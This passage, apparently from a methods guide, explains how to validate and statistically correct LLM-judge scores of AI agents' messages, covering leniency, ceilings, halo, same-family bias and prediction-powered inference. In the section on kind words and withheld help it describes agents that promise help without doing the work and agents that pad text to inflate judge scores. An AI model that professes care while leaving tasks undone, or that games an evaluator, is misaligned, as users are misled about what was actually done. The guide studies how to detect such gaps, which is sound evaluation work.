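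Two annotators scored 50 of the replies the judge scored. With all four criteria combined, the judge's rank correlation with each annotator was at least 0.90. On grounding alone, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.68, and the judge's scores were 0.56 and 0.94 points higher than the annotators'. On relevance, they were 0.18 and 0.28 points higher. The large error on grounding was not visible in the combined correlation because the judge agreed almost perfectly with the annotators on the yes-or-no questions.

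The size of the error depends on which annotator the judge is compared with. The two annotators differed by 0.38 points on average for grounding, and their kappa was only 0.20. The gap with the judge was larger for the annotator trained in psychology. Barmina and colleagues suggest that people judged the replies against psychological theory in general, while the judge scored them by what was reasonable given a one-line request. They didn't test this explanation, and they leave open which standard is better.

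If a judge adds the same amount to every score, comparisons between agents are still fair, but this judge probably added more to some replies than to others. One annotator gave very low grounding scores to some short refusals that contained little more than a safety statement and a list of resources, while the judge rated them highly. An agent that often writes such refusals would gain more from the judge's leniency than one that doesn't. The researcher should calculate the difference between judge and human scores separately for each agent and each kind of message, because one overall average could hide uneven leniency.

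In the essay study, adjusting the judges' scores to match a set of human-scored essays removed each judge's overall strictness or leniency, but not the judges' disagreements about particular essays. The adjustment may also apply to only one wording of the rubric. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the order of judges from strict to lenient hardly changed in Portuguese (a Kendall's τ of 0.89) but changed considerably for a set of English essays (0.56).

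Some of a judge's leniency may come from the numbers on the scale. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers reverse a rubric's numbering but keep the descriptions. On the communion scale, 1 would then describe the most caring message and 5 the least. A judge that follows the descriptions should still choose the same description, so subtracting its new score from 6 should give the old score.

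The test subtracts the judge's ordinary inconsistency between runs. If a judge agrees with itself on 90% of messages when the ordinary rubric is repeated, and on 80% when the numbering is reversed, the numbering accounts for 10 percentage points of the disagreement. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the judge agreed with itself no more often after the reversal than on an ordinary repeat. Larger models were not necessarily less sensitive to numbering. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 was more sensitive than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of five benchmarks.

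Averaging the scores from the two versions can help. If a judge adds 0.3 to every score it gives, a message looks 0.3 points warmer on the ordinary scale and 0.3 points colder on the reversed scale, so the errors cancel. Averaging doubles the number of calls, though, and doesn't correct for a judge that reads the descriptions generously.

### Ceilings

A lenient judge can understate the difference between agents because it cannot raise scores that are already at the top of the scale. Suppose one agent writes three messages that deserve 3, 4 and 5 out of 5, and another writes three that deserve 4, 5 and 5. Their averages differ by 0.67. A judge that adds a point wherever it can will give the first agent 4, 5 and 5 and the second agent 5, 5 and 5, which halves the difference.

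*Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case. The inhabitants of its simulated town are language-model agents with an emotional state that carries over from one conversation to the next. Three judges scored the agents' conversations on qualities including empathy, believability and communication. Agents running on GPT-5.2 received these communication scores out of 10:

| Judge | Without lasting emotions | With lasting emotions | Gain |
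|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.41 | 9.20 | 3.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.47 | 9.57 | 3.10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.61 | 9.25 | 1.64 |

The judges gave the improved agents nearly the same scores but disagreed on the original ones. GPT-5.1 scored the original agents 2.2 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, so its scores had less room to rise. The judges' rankings for communication still correlated at 0.91 on average.

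Graduate-level linguists scored some of the conversations and agreed fairly well with one another on communication (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.737). They agreed less with the judge, which Fu and colleagues attribute to a ceiling in the judge's scores. The study's headline figure for agreement between people and the judge, 0.825, does not reveal this problem. It pools all the qualities and is higher than the figure for any single quality, the highest being 0.732 for believability. Pooling probably raised it because raters also get credit for agreeing that one quality scores higher than another. The figure also comes from three people and one judge, so half of the pairs of raters are two people and don't include the judge.

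A rubric can also cause a ceiling effect. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a judge scored lesson activities from several AI systems near the maximum on criteria such as inclusivity. Teachers' numerical ratings didn't clearly separate the systems either, but their written comments described clear differences in creativity and usefulness.

A researcher can detect a ceiling by counting how many messages get the top score and asking people to compare some of them in pairs. If people consistently prefer some 5s to others, the scale doesn't go high enough to separate the best messages. Making the description of a 5 more demanding spreads the scores out, but the new scores can't be compared with earlier ones. The judge can instead compare the top messages in pairs, which ranks them but doesn't show how good they are.

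### Halo

Suppose an agent writes, "I blamed the interface and let you redo my work. I'm sorry, and next time I'll check my own clicks first." The message deserves a high score for meaning-making, but the good impression it makes could also raise its scores for communion, honesty and conscientiousness. This is the halo effect, which is strong in human raters and which psychologists have documented since Edward Thorndike's work in 1920. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 customer-service conversations for satisfaction, respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return. The five ratings correlated with one another at 0.61 to 0.97, and *GAUGE* treats them as roughly one measure of whether the conversation felt good.

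If every pair of qualities has the same correlation *r*, one estimate of how many separate measurements *k* scores amount to is

effective number of scores = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*²)

Six scores that correlate at 0.80 are worth about 1.4 separate ones, and six that correlate at 0.50 are worth about 2.7.

High correlations between traits aren't always an error, because caring agents may also be reflective. Sunkavalli therefore accounted for the quality of each essay, the strictness of each judge and the difficulty of each of the exam's five criteria, then checked whether the remaining differences in scores were correlated. If a judge who gave an essay unexpectedly high marks for grammar also tended to give it unexpectedly high marks for argument, that correlation would count as a halo effect.

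When Sunkavalli compared judges and human raters on the same scoring system, no judge had more halo than the more halo-prone of the two humans. In an initial comparison, the judges appeared to have as much halo as trained human raters, or more, but the two groups were scored on different systems. The study therefore gives no good reason to think judges are more prone to halo than people. However, it concerns essays, and an impression of someone's personality may spread more easily from one rating to another.

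For agents' messages, the simplest check is to compare the correlations in the judge's scores with those in human scores. Human scores contain more noise, which lowers their correlations, so the researcher first has to correct both sets:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one quality × reliability of the other)

Suppose the judge's scores for communion and meaning-making correlate at 0.72, and both have a reliability of 0.90. Corrected for unreliability, the correlation is 0.72 ÷ 0.90, or 0.80. If the human scores correlate at 0.30 and both have a reliability of 0.60, the corrected correlation is 0.50. The two qualities appear more closely linked in the judge's scores than in the human scores. With 200 labelled messages, the corrected human correlation is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction, so a much smaller gap would be weak evidence of a difference.

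Human scores are a poor standard for this test if the same person scores both qualities, because that person's own halo effect will inflate the correlation. It is better to have one group of people score communion and another score meaning-making on the same messages.

The usual remedy for halo is to score each quality in a separate call. Rao and Callison-Burch chose separate calls as their main method for this reason, and *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for running judges, makes them standard. In Sunkavalli's test, separate calls cut halo by half. The remaining halo may persist because the judge still reads the whole message in each call, so an admirable message can make the same impression every time.

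### Judges and agents from the same family

A judge may prefer text from models of its own family. If it does, a Claude judge would overrate agents that run on Claude.

A high average score for Claude agents isn't enough to show this, since the agents may deserve it. Bodhwani and colleagues had both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 score 25 customer-service agents built on models from six providers. GPT-5.5 was stricter overall, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. To separate strictness from favouritism, they calculated

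same-family effect = (Claude judge − GPT judge, on Claude agents) − (Claude judge − GPT judge, on other agents)

The result was 0.75 points. With the older judges Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, it was 0.67.

Bodhwani and colleagues call this self-preference, but the formula can't show which judge is biased. The effect would be the same if GPT-5.5 underrated Claude agents, and some of their other results suggest it did. Opus 4.8 ranked three OpenAI agents above every Claude agent, although the agent that completed the most tasks ran on Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 ranked agents running on Qwen3-235B, which completed 57% and 59% of their tasks, above two running on Claude Opus 4.6, which completed 84% and 87%. Task completion isn't a perfect standard, because the judges also scored service and adherence to company policy, but these rankings give little reason to think that only the Claude judge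 was biased.

Human scores are a better check for family bias than a second judge's scores. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compares a judge with three human raters on work that people had produced with GPT and Claude models. The judge scored the GPT work 0.33 points above the human average and the Claude work 0.15 points above it. The difference of 0.18 could be due to chance (p = .07). *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found no family bias in marking exam answers. The bias may therefore be small or absent when the criteria are definite, but this would need to be tested for communion.

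Many researchers avoid the problem by never letting a judge score a model from its own provider, as Contreras did. This creates another problem when the agents come from several providers, because agents from different providers are scored by different panels. Suppose a Claude judge, a GPT judge and a Gemini judge would give the same message 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8, and three agents all write messages of this quality.

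| Agent runs on | Judges | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | GPT, Gemini | 3.6 |
| GPT | Claude, Gemini | 3.4 |
| Gemini | Claude, GPT | 3.2 |

The ranking reflects only which judge did not score each agent. The researcher can reduce this error by having all three judges score a common set of messages and subtracting the differences in strictness. If those messages come from the same three families, any favouritism will distort the estimates of strictness, so messages written by people or by a model from a fourth provider are safer. A simpler option is to use one judge from a provider that supplies none of the agents, though that judge may still prefer the style of a family whose output was in its training data.

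### Kind words and withheld help

Suppose a colleague's upload has failed three times, and an agent replies, "I'm so sorry, that must be exhausting. I'll rebuild the sheet for you tonight." A judge that reads only the message might give it a 4 on the communion scale for offering help that the agent's task didn't require. But according to the tool log, the agent never opened the file. It makes ten such promises in a month and keeps one, while a second agent answers ten requests with "Noted." and does the work for nine of them.

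| | Average from messages | Average from messages and tool logs |
|---|---|---|
| Warm agent | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Curt agent | 1.0 | 3.7 |

When the judge has the logs, it gives each act of help a 4 and each broken promise a 3, since the warm agent did pay attention to its colleague's situation. It gives the request that the curt agent ignored a 1. A rubric could reasonably score broken promises lower than 3, which would widen the gap between the agents. The first column, which measures professed care, ranks the agents in the opposite order from the second, which comes closer to measuring enacted care.

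Agreement with people won't reveal this error if the people also read only the messages. GAUGE tested how far approval and results can differ. The agents dealt with simulated customers who wanted, for example, to change an order, and automatic checks, mostly of the shop's or airline's database, showed whether each agent had done the job. The three human raters found 40 of the 150 conversations satisfying. The agent had failed in 23 of these 40 (57.5%), almost exactly the failure rate for all 150 (57.3%). Two language-model judges reproduced the human satisfaction ratings well, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.83, so a researcher who compared them only with people would have concluded that they worked well.

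A percentage based on forty conversations is imprecise, but over all 150 the correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.15, so a useful positive relationship is unlikely. The sample included agents that Bodhwani and colleagues had deliberately impaired. One agent, limited to six steps, completed none of its tasks, yet its conversations got an average satisfaction rating of 4.64 out of 7. The same model with its standard settings completed 67% of its tasks and averaged 4.15. A conversation that stops halfway can still read as polite and helpful.

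Bodhwani and colleagues compared two judges on a larger set of about 3,700 conversations. One played a customer and saw neither the task nor the tool calls. The other played a supervisor, saw both, and scored service, policy and whether the problem was solved.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Customer's view (out of 7) | Supervisor's view (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, temperature 0.7 | 37% | 5.60 | 2.54 |
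| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 5.56 | 5.62 |

The judge with the customer's view couldn't distinguish these two agents. Over the whole set, its probability of scoring a successful conversation above a failed one was 0.49, no better than guessing, compared with 0.73 for the judge with the supervisor's view. Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on the evidence it can see, not on how capable it is. The comparison doesn't fully support this conclusion because the two judges also had different instructions. A researcher could isolate the effect of the logs by giving one judge the same rubric with and without them.

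Reading the logs didn't solve the problem either. Of the conversations that the supervisor judges approved in a set of 150 rated by people, about half had failed. The supervisor's ranking of all 25 agents correlated at 0.94 with their success rates, but when two agents' success rates were within 10 percentage points of each other, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time, compared with 1% for pairs further apart. Averaging four judges gave the same 31%, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Only declining to rank pairs with very close scores helped. This halved the error rate on the remaining pairs but left more than half of the similar pairs unranked.

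Satisfaction is still a valid measure of how a conversation feels to the person in it. That is worth knowing, and under some definitions of communion it is the main thing to measure. But it is a mistake to report satisfaction as evidence of what the agent did.

Tool logs are also incomplete evidence of care. They show that the warm agent didn't open the file, but not whether it lacked permission or received a more urgent task an hour later. A study that samples messages misses help that an agent gives without mentioning it, such as repairing a colleague's sheet. To include such cases, the researcher can start from the requests for help in the log, check what each agent did over the following day, and report the share of requests that led to action.

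### Missing context and unstated norms

Even a judge that scores only the wording can misread a message without the rest of the thread. "You always know how to brighten my day" is affectionate after a joke but hostile after a colleague has deleted a file. The researcher can score a few hundred messages twice, once alone and once with the preceding messages, and have people read the cases where the score changes. If the records lack that context, the judge needs a way to avoid guessing, such as the "cannot assess" option in *Autorubric*. This option is separate from "not applicable" on the communion scale. Using it leaves gaps in the data that may not be random, because close colleagues rely most on things they have already said.

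A rubric can also contain assumptions about where the user lives. One PsychoSafe criterion is whether a reply points to a helpline or other resource, and the prompt lists US and British numbers. A reply that gives a British number to someone in Nairobi would meet this criterion. Barmina and colleagues tested only English and say future work should look at other cultures and languages.

The communion scale has a similar weakness. It gives a 2 to polite words that would fit any recipient, on the assumption that personal remarks show more care than set phrases. In an office where people show respect through set phrases, a careful formal greeting could show more care than a chatty question about someone's weekend. To find out whether this matters, the researcher can ask people from each group that works with the agents to score the same messages, and compare the judge with each group. If the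 groups disagree, the judge can't match all of them, and the researcher has to state whose reading the score represents.

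## Correcting judge scores with a small set of human labels

After deciding whose interpretation of communion to use as the standard, a researcher can correct the judge's average for an agent with a few dozen scores from those people. In the running example, the judge's scores on the stratified sample of 120 outputs gave the first agent an average of 1.69, with a standard error of 0.055 and a 95% interval from 1.58 to 1.80. The interval accounts for random variation in the sampling of outputs and in the judge's scoring, but not for a judge that scores everything too generously.

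Suppose people would have given the agent's 2,000 outputs an average score of 1.39. The interval already excludes that value. Collecting four times as many judge scores would only narrow the interval around the wrong average, to about 1.64 to 1.74.

### Adding the average error back

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from a simple identity. For any output, the human score equals the judge's score plus the difference between the two. The same is true of averages over the whole log, so a researcher can estimate the two parts separately. The first needs many cheap judge scores, and the second needs a small set of outputs that both people and the judge have scored:

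corrected mean = judge average + average of (human score − judge score)

If the judge scores 0.30 too high on average, the first part is 0.30 too high and the second part is −0.30, so the bias cancels, whatever its size.

In the example, the researcher draws another 36 outputs at random from the agent's log. People give them an average of 1.45 and the judge gives them 1.75. The corrected mean is therefore 1.69 − 0.30, or 1.39. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, so their average has a standard error of 0.6 ÷ √36, or 0.10. The two samples are independent, which means that their variances add:

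standard error = √(0.055² + 0.10²) = 0.114

The new interval runs from 1.17 to 1.61. It is about twice as wide as the judge's own interval because it includes uncertainty about the judge's bias.

The mean of the 36 human labels alone would have a standard error of about 0.17, if they vary as much as the judge's scores. Reaching 0.114 without the judge would take about 79 human labels, so using the judge saves about 43. Having the judge score more would help little, because with 36 labels the standard error can't fall below 0.10 even if the judge scores the whole log. Increasing the number of human labels to 100 would lower the standard error from 0.114 to 0.081.

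In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026) tested the method on real agent records with GLIDE, a software library they wrote for this purpose. They used R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations between users and agents that experts had labelled safe or risky. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled 65.5% of the conversations risky, while the experts labelled 52.5% risky. Martinon and colleagues hid all but 100 of the expert labels, estimated the share of risky conversations, and repeated this 1,000 times, keeping different labels each time.

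| Method | Average width of 90% interval | Equivalent number of expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 expert labels alone | 16.4 points | 100 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 13.7 points | 143 |
| The same, with more labels where the judge was unsure | 13.5 points | 148 |
| The same, stratified by type of application | 13.1 points | 157 |
| Judge alone | 6.6 points | none (misses the true share) |

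The corrected intervals were 16–20% narrower than those from human labels alone, and they contained the true share about as often as they should. The interval from judge scores alone was the narrowest, at 3.3 points either side of the estimate, but it missed the true share because the estimate was 13 points off.

### What the correction assumes

The method works even with a poor judge, which only makes the interval wider, but the labelled outputs need to be representative of the log. If the researcher asks people to label only messages that looked odd, the average difference between human and judge scores describes odd messages and may not hold for the whole log.

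The judge also has to score both sets of outputs with the same prompt and context, and the researcher must use different labelled outputs to develop the rubric. If the researcher rewords the rubric until the judge matches people on the 36 outputs used for the correction, the judge's error will be smaller on those outputs than in the rest of the log.

As with sampling, the standard error has to be clustered when several differences come from the same thread, and the total score and the share of scorable outputs have to be corrected separately when some answers are "not applicable".

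The interval also assumes a bell curve, and 36 labels are rather few for that assumption. If the judge scores a single output four points too high, the average difference moves by 0.11. Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 labels as a rule of thumb. With fewer, they build the interval by resampling the data, much as Schessl did with conversations.

### When the judge and people barely agree

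The running example assumes a good judge. Its scores differ from human scores with a standard deviation of 0.6, which implies a correlation of about 0.83 if both sets of scores vary equally. On single chatbot answers, the correlation between Contreras's judges' scores and people's scores was only 0.60 for guardedness and 0.14 for deference. If the correlation in the example were 0.50, the corrected mean would have a standard error of 0.18, slightly worse than the 0.17 from using the human labels alone.

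A tuned version of the method, PPI++, avoids this loss by giving the judge less weight:

tuned mean = human average + λ × (judge average on the large sample − judge average on the labelled outputs)

With λ at 1, the estimate is the plain correction, 1.45 + (1.69 − 1.75) = 1.39. With λ at 0, it is the human average alone. The best λ is the slope of the line that predicts human scores from judge scores, reduced a little because the judge's average on the large sample is uncertain. In the example, the best λ is about 0.75, which gives a mean of 1.41 and a standard error of 0.105. If the correlation between judge and human scores were 0.50, the best λ would be about 0.45 and the standard error 0.149. In large samples, the estimate with the best λ is never less precise than the human average alone.

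For simple random samples, the gain depends on the correlation *r* between human and judge scores, the number of labelled outputs *n* and the number *N* that only the judge has scored:

variance compared with labels alone = 1 − *r*² ÷ (1 + *n* ÷ *N*)

On R-Judge, the correlation *r* between judge scores and human labels was 0.59. At that correlation, 100 human labels combined with judge scores should give an estimate as precise as about 140 human labels alone. Martinon and colleagues found that they matched 143. With unlimited judge scores, 100 human labels would match about 156 at the correlation for guardedness, but only 102 at the correlation for deference.

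Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same relationship to plan a study. Researchers often collect human ratings to show that a judge is good enough, then drop them and report the judge's scores. Kim argues for keeping the human ratings in the final estimate and working out in advance how many to collect. If the aim is the precision of *n*\* human labels, the judge scores *N* outputs in total, and *R*² is the squared correlation, Kim's formula can be rearranged as

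human labels needed = *N* × (1 − *R*²) ÷ (*N* ÷ *n*\* − *R*²)

With an *R*² of 0.7 and 2,000 judged outputs, 65 human labels give the same precision as 200 human labels alone. Judging more outputs cannot reduce the number of labels needed below 60. To match the precision of 100 human labels alone, doubling the judged outputs from 200 to 400 cuts the labels needed from 33 to 25 if *R*² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if it is 0.1. The researcher has to estimate *R*² from a pilot, and if the estimate is too high, the study will have too few labels.

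### Correcting yes-or-no labels

When a rubric asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message offers help, a judge can label a true yes as no or a true no as yes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) corrects for both errors using the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of true yeses it labels yes, and its specificity, which is the share of true noes it labels no.

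Suppose 30 of 100 messages offer help, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It finds 27 of the 30 and wrongly adds 21 of the other 70, so it reports 48%. The correction works backwards:

corrected share = (judge's share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 0.18 ÷ 0.6, or 30%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

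This judge overstates any true share below 75% and understates any above it. It also makes agents look more alike. If a second agent offers help in 60% of its messages, the judge's estimate is 66%, so a real gap of 30 points between the two agents shrinks to 18.

The researcher has to estimate both error rates from labelled messages, which adds uncertainty. Let *p* be the judge's share of yeses in *n* messages and θ the corrected share. Let *a* be the sensitivity, from *m*₁ messages that people labelled yes, and *b* the specificity, from *m*₀ messages that they labelled no. Then

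standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + θ² × *a*(1 − *a*) ÷ *m*₁ + (1 − θ)² × *b*(1 − *b*) ÷ *m*₀) ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)

Lee and colleagues add minor adjustments for small samples. In their simulations with 200 labels, the adjusted 95% intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time, while intervals from the judge alone almost never did, except at a few values of the true share.

The correction can still give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. In the example, suppose the judge labels 1,000 messages and people label a random 200 of them, marking 60 as yes. The standard error would be 5.6 percentage points for the corrected share, 3.2 for the 200 human labels alone, and 2.8 for tuned prediction-powered inference. Under Lee and colleagues' condition, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both for this correction to beat human labels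 alone, even with unlimited judging. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

The error-rate correction has an advantage over subtracting the average difference when the labels come from a different period. Suppose people labelled messages in a month when the agent offered help 60% of the time and the judge reported 66%, an average difference of 6 points. The next month, the true share fell to 30% and the judge reported 48%. Subtracting 6 points gives 42%, while the error-rate formula still gives the correct 30%.

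This correction works only if the judge's error rates stay the same. An agent that starts padding its messages could change those rates, because the judge may score padding as help. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses, then combining the corrected shares.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative for very small sets of labels. The method estimates the true share and both of the judge's error rates together, and keeps the error rates within a range that is plausible given the labelled messages. This adds a little bias but reduces noise. It reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other unstratified methods, and a stratified version reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest with few labels.

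A five-point communion scale would need 20 error rates, because the judge can mistake each of the five true scores for any of the other four. Rare scores would have hardly any human labels from which to estimate those rates. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories, but a researcher who wants only an average can use the simpler correction based on differences.

### Where to spend the labels

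A judge may be accurate on file listings and erratic on chats. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, therefore apply the correction within each stratum and weight the results by the stratum's share of the whole. The best way to divide the labels resembles Neyman allocation, but it uses the standard deviation of the human–judge differences instead of that of the scores. (In the tuned version, the judge's score is first multiplied by λ.)

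The 36 labels in the example might divide like this:

| Kind of output | Share of log | Judge minus human | Standard deviation of difference | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task message | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 19 |
| Chat | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 11 |
| Memory note | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 6 |

The weighted bias is still 0.30, and the standard error of the corrected mean falls from 0.114 to 0.103. Without the weights, the bias would appear to be 0.38.

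Chats get extra labels because the judge's error varies unpredictably from one chat to the next. Even a large error would need only one label to detect if it were constant, such as the judge always scoring chats exactly 0.75 too high. Six labels are too few to estimate well how much the error varies on memory notes. Martinon and colleagues require at least 50 labels per stratum, which would mean 150 labels for this one agent.

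Fisch and colleagues grouped outputs by the judge's score because a judge may be more reliable at some scores than at others. On Seahorse, a set of machine-written summaries that people had checked against their sources, 300 human labels with this stratified method gave about the same precision as 600 human labels alone. The stratified method's confidence intervals were up to about 20% narrower than those from human labels alone, compared with about 10% for the unstratified method. In a simulation where the groups didn't differ, stratifying neither helped nor hurt.

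Labelling some groups at a higher rate than others usually saves little on its own. In one of Kim's examples, a researcher has 1,000 outputs in two equal groups, with an *R*² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, and wants the precision of 200 labels. The best plan takes 33 labels from the first group and 61 from the second, for a total of 94, compared with about 101 if both groups are labelled at the same rate. The largest saving Kim reports is 12.9%, for groups with an *R*² of 0.8 and 0.1. With 0.6 and 0.3, the saving is just over 2%. Labelling each group in proportion to its size is therefore a reasonable default, and it avoids guessing where the judge is weakest.

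Differences in the judge's accuracy between qualities may matter more. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and judges ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. A researcher who wants equally precise averages for six qualities would need many more human labels for the ones the judge scores less accurately.

The researcher can also use the judge's confidence to choose which outputs people label. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) asked a model how confident it was in each of its labels, then made the less confident ones more likely to go to a person. To keep the estimate unbiased, they divided each human–judge difference by the message's probability of selection. A difference of −1 on a message with a 50% chance of selection counts as −2, because it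 also stands for a similar message that nobody labelled. The method needed over 25% fewer human labels in studies of politeness, stance and media bias.

The savings depend on the judge being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. If it is confident in its score for a stock line that people find hollow, the message might have only a 2% chance of being selected for human labeling, and the difference between the human label and the judge's score would be weighted by fifty if it were selected. The estimate would remain unbiased but become very noisy. On R-Judge, selecting by confidence did slightly worse than stratifying by type of application, which required no confidence scores.

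The best labels for correcting the judge's average score may not be the best for measuring how well it agrees with people. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) drew 20 random sets of outputs and compared the judge with other language models on each. People then labeled the set on which the judge's agreement with those models was closest to its agreement with them across all the outputs. On average, this method needed 32.5% fewer labels than random selection to estimate agreement with people equally well. But it beat random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials, and a researcher normally gets one trial. Because the chosen set isn't a simple random sample, the usual confidence interval for a corrected average may not be valid.

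### Validation sets spread evenly over the judge's scores

Researchers often choose outputs for humans to label so that each judge score appears equally often, because a random sample might contain almost no 5s. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* did this with 135 items for each judge. Its caution about the agreement figures matters more for agents' messages, where one score is often much more common than the others.

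Suppose a judge flags 5% of the messages in a log as mocking a colleague. The researcher has people label 50 flagged messages and 50 unflagged ones. They find that 40 of the flagged messages and 2 of the unflagged ones are mocking.

| | In the 100 labelled messages | In the whole log |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that people call mocking | 42% | 7.8% |
| Same label from judge and people | 88% | 95.2% |
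| Kappa | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The judge's mistakes are the same in both columns. Kappa is higher in the labelled set because half of those messages are flagged, and kappa, like an intraclass correlation, rises when the items differ more. The percentage of matching labels is lower in the labelled set because the even split includes fewer easy cases.

Weighting the labelled messages corrects both the agreement figures and the estimated rate of mocking messages. Each message's weight is its group's share of the log divided by that group's share of the labelled set. Flagged messages make up 5% of the log but half of the labelled set, so each gets a weight of 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1. Each of the others gets 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9. The labelled set contains 40 mocking messages that were flagged and 2 that weren't, so the weighted count is 40 × 0.1 + 2 × 1.9 = 7.8 out of 100.

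Almost half of that figure comes from two messages. A third one among the unflagged messages would raise the estimate to 9.7%, so the even split has left the researcher with too few labels for the unflagged messages, which make up most of the log. An even split works well for checking whether the judge's rare scores are right, but poorly for estimating an average.

### Whose average, and for how long

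The corrected mean estimates the average score that these raters would give under these instructions. In the PsychoSafe study, the corrected score for psychological grounding would differ by 0.38 points depending on which of the two annotators' labels were used, and an interval built from either annotator's labels wouldn't include that uncertainty. Having several people label each output helps if they resemble the readers the researcher cares about.

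The raters' blind spots also carry over, including any broken promises that they miss because they see no tool logs.

A new judge needs a new correction, even if the judge is only an updated version of the old one. The researcher can reuse the human labels by having the new judge score the same 36 outputs and recalculating the differences between its scores and the human ones, as long as nobody used those outputs to choose or tune the new judge. If the agent's model, instructions or work changes, the old outputs no longer represent the new ones, and people have to label a new sample.

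A correction estimated on one agent can be wrong for another that produces a different mix of outputs. The second agent in the sampling section had the same judge averages for each kind of output as the first but chatted more, so its overall average was 2.05. If the judge's errors for each kind of output are also the same, the judge's bias is 0.30 for the first agent and 0.42 for the second. Subtracting 0.30 from both averages leaves a gap of 0.36 between the agents, but the true gap is 0.24. The researcher can fix this without new labels by weighting the judge's error for each kind of output by that kind's share of the second agent's outputs.

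Weighting doesn't help if the judge scores one agent too high because of its style within the same kind of output. This might happen if the agent pads its text or comes from the judge's own model family. Only human labels on that agent's outputs would reveal the problem. Labelling 36 outputs from each of 12 agents for one quality takes 432 labels, or about seven hours and $144 at the rates used earlier.

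Separate corrections also make close comparisons harder. With a standard error of 0.114 for each agent, researchers can distinguish two agents' scores from noise only if they differ by about 0.32. A shared correction cancels out of the difference, which returns the limit to 0.15, but this assumes the judge has the same average error for both agents. Without that assumption, researchers would need about 165 labels per agent to detect a difference of 0.20.
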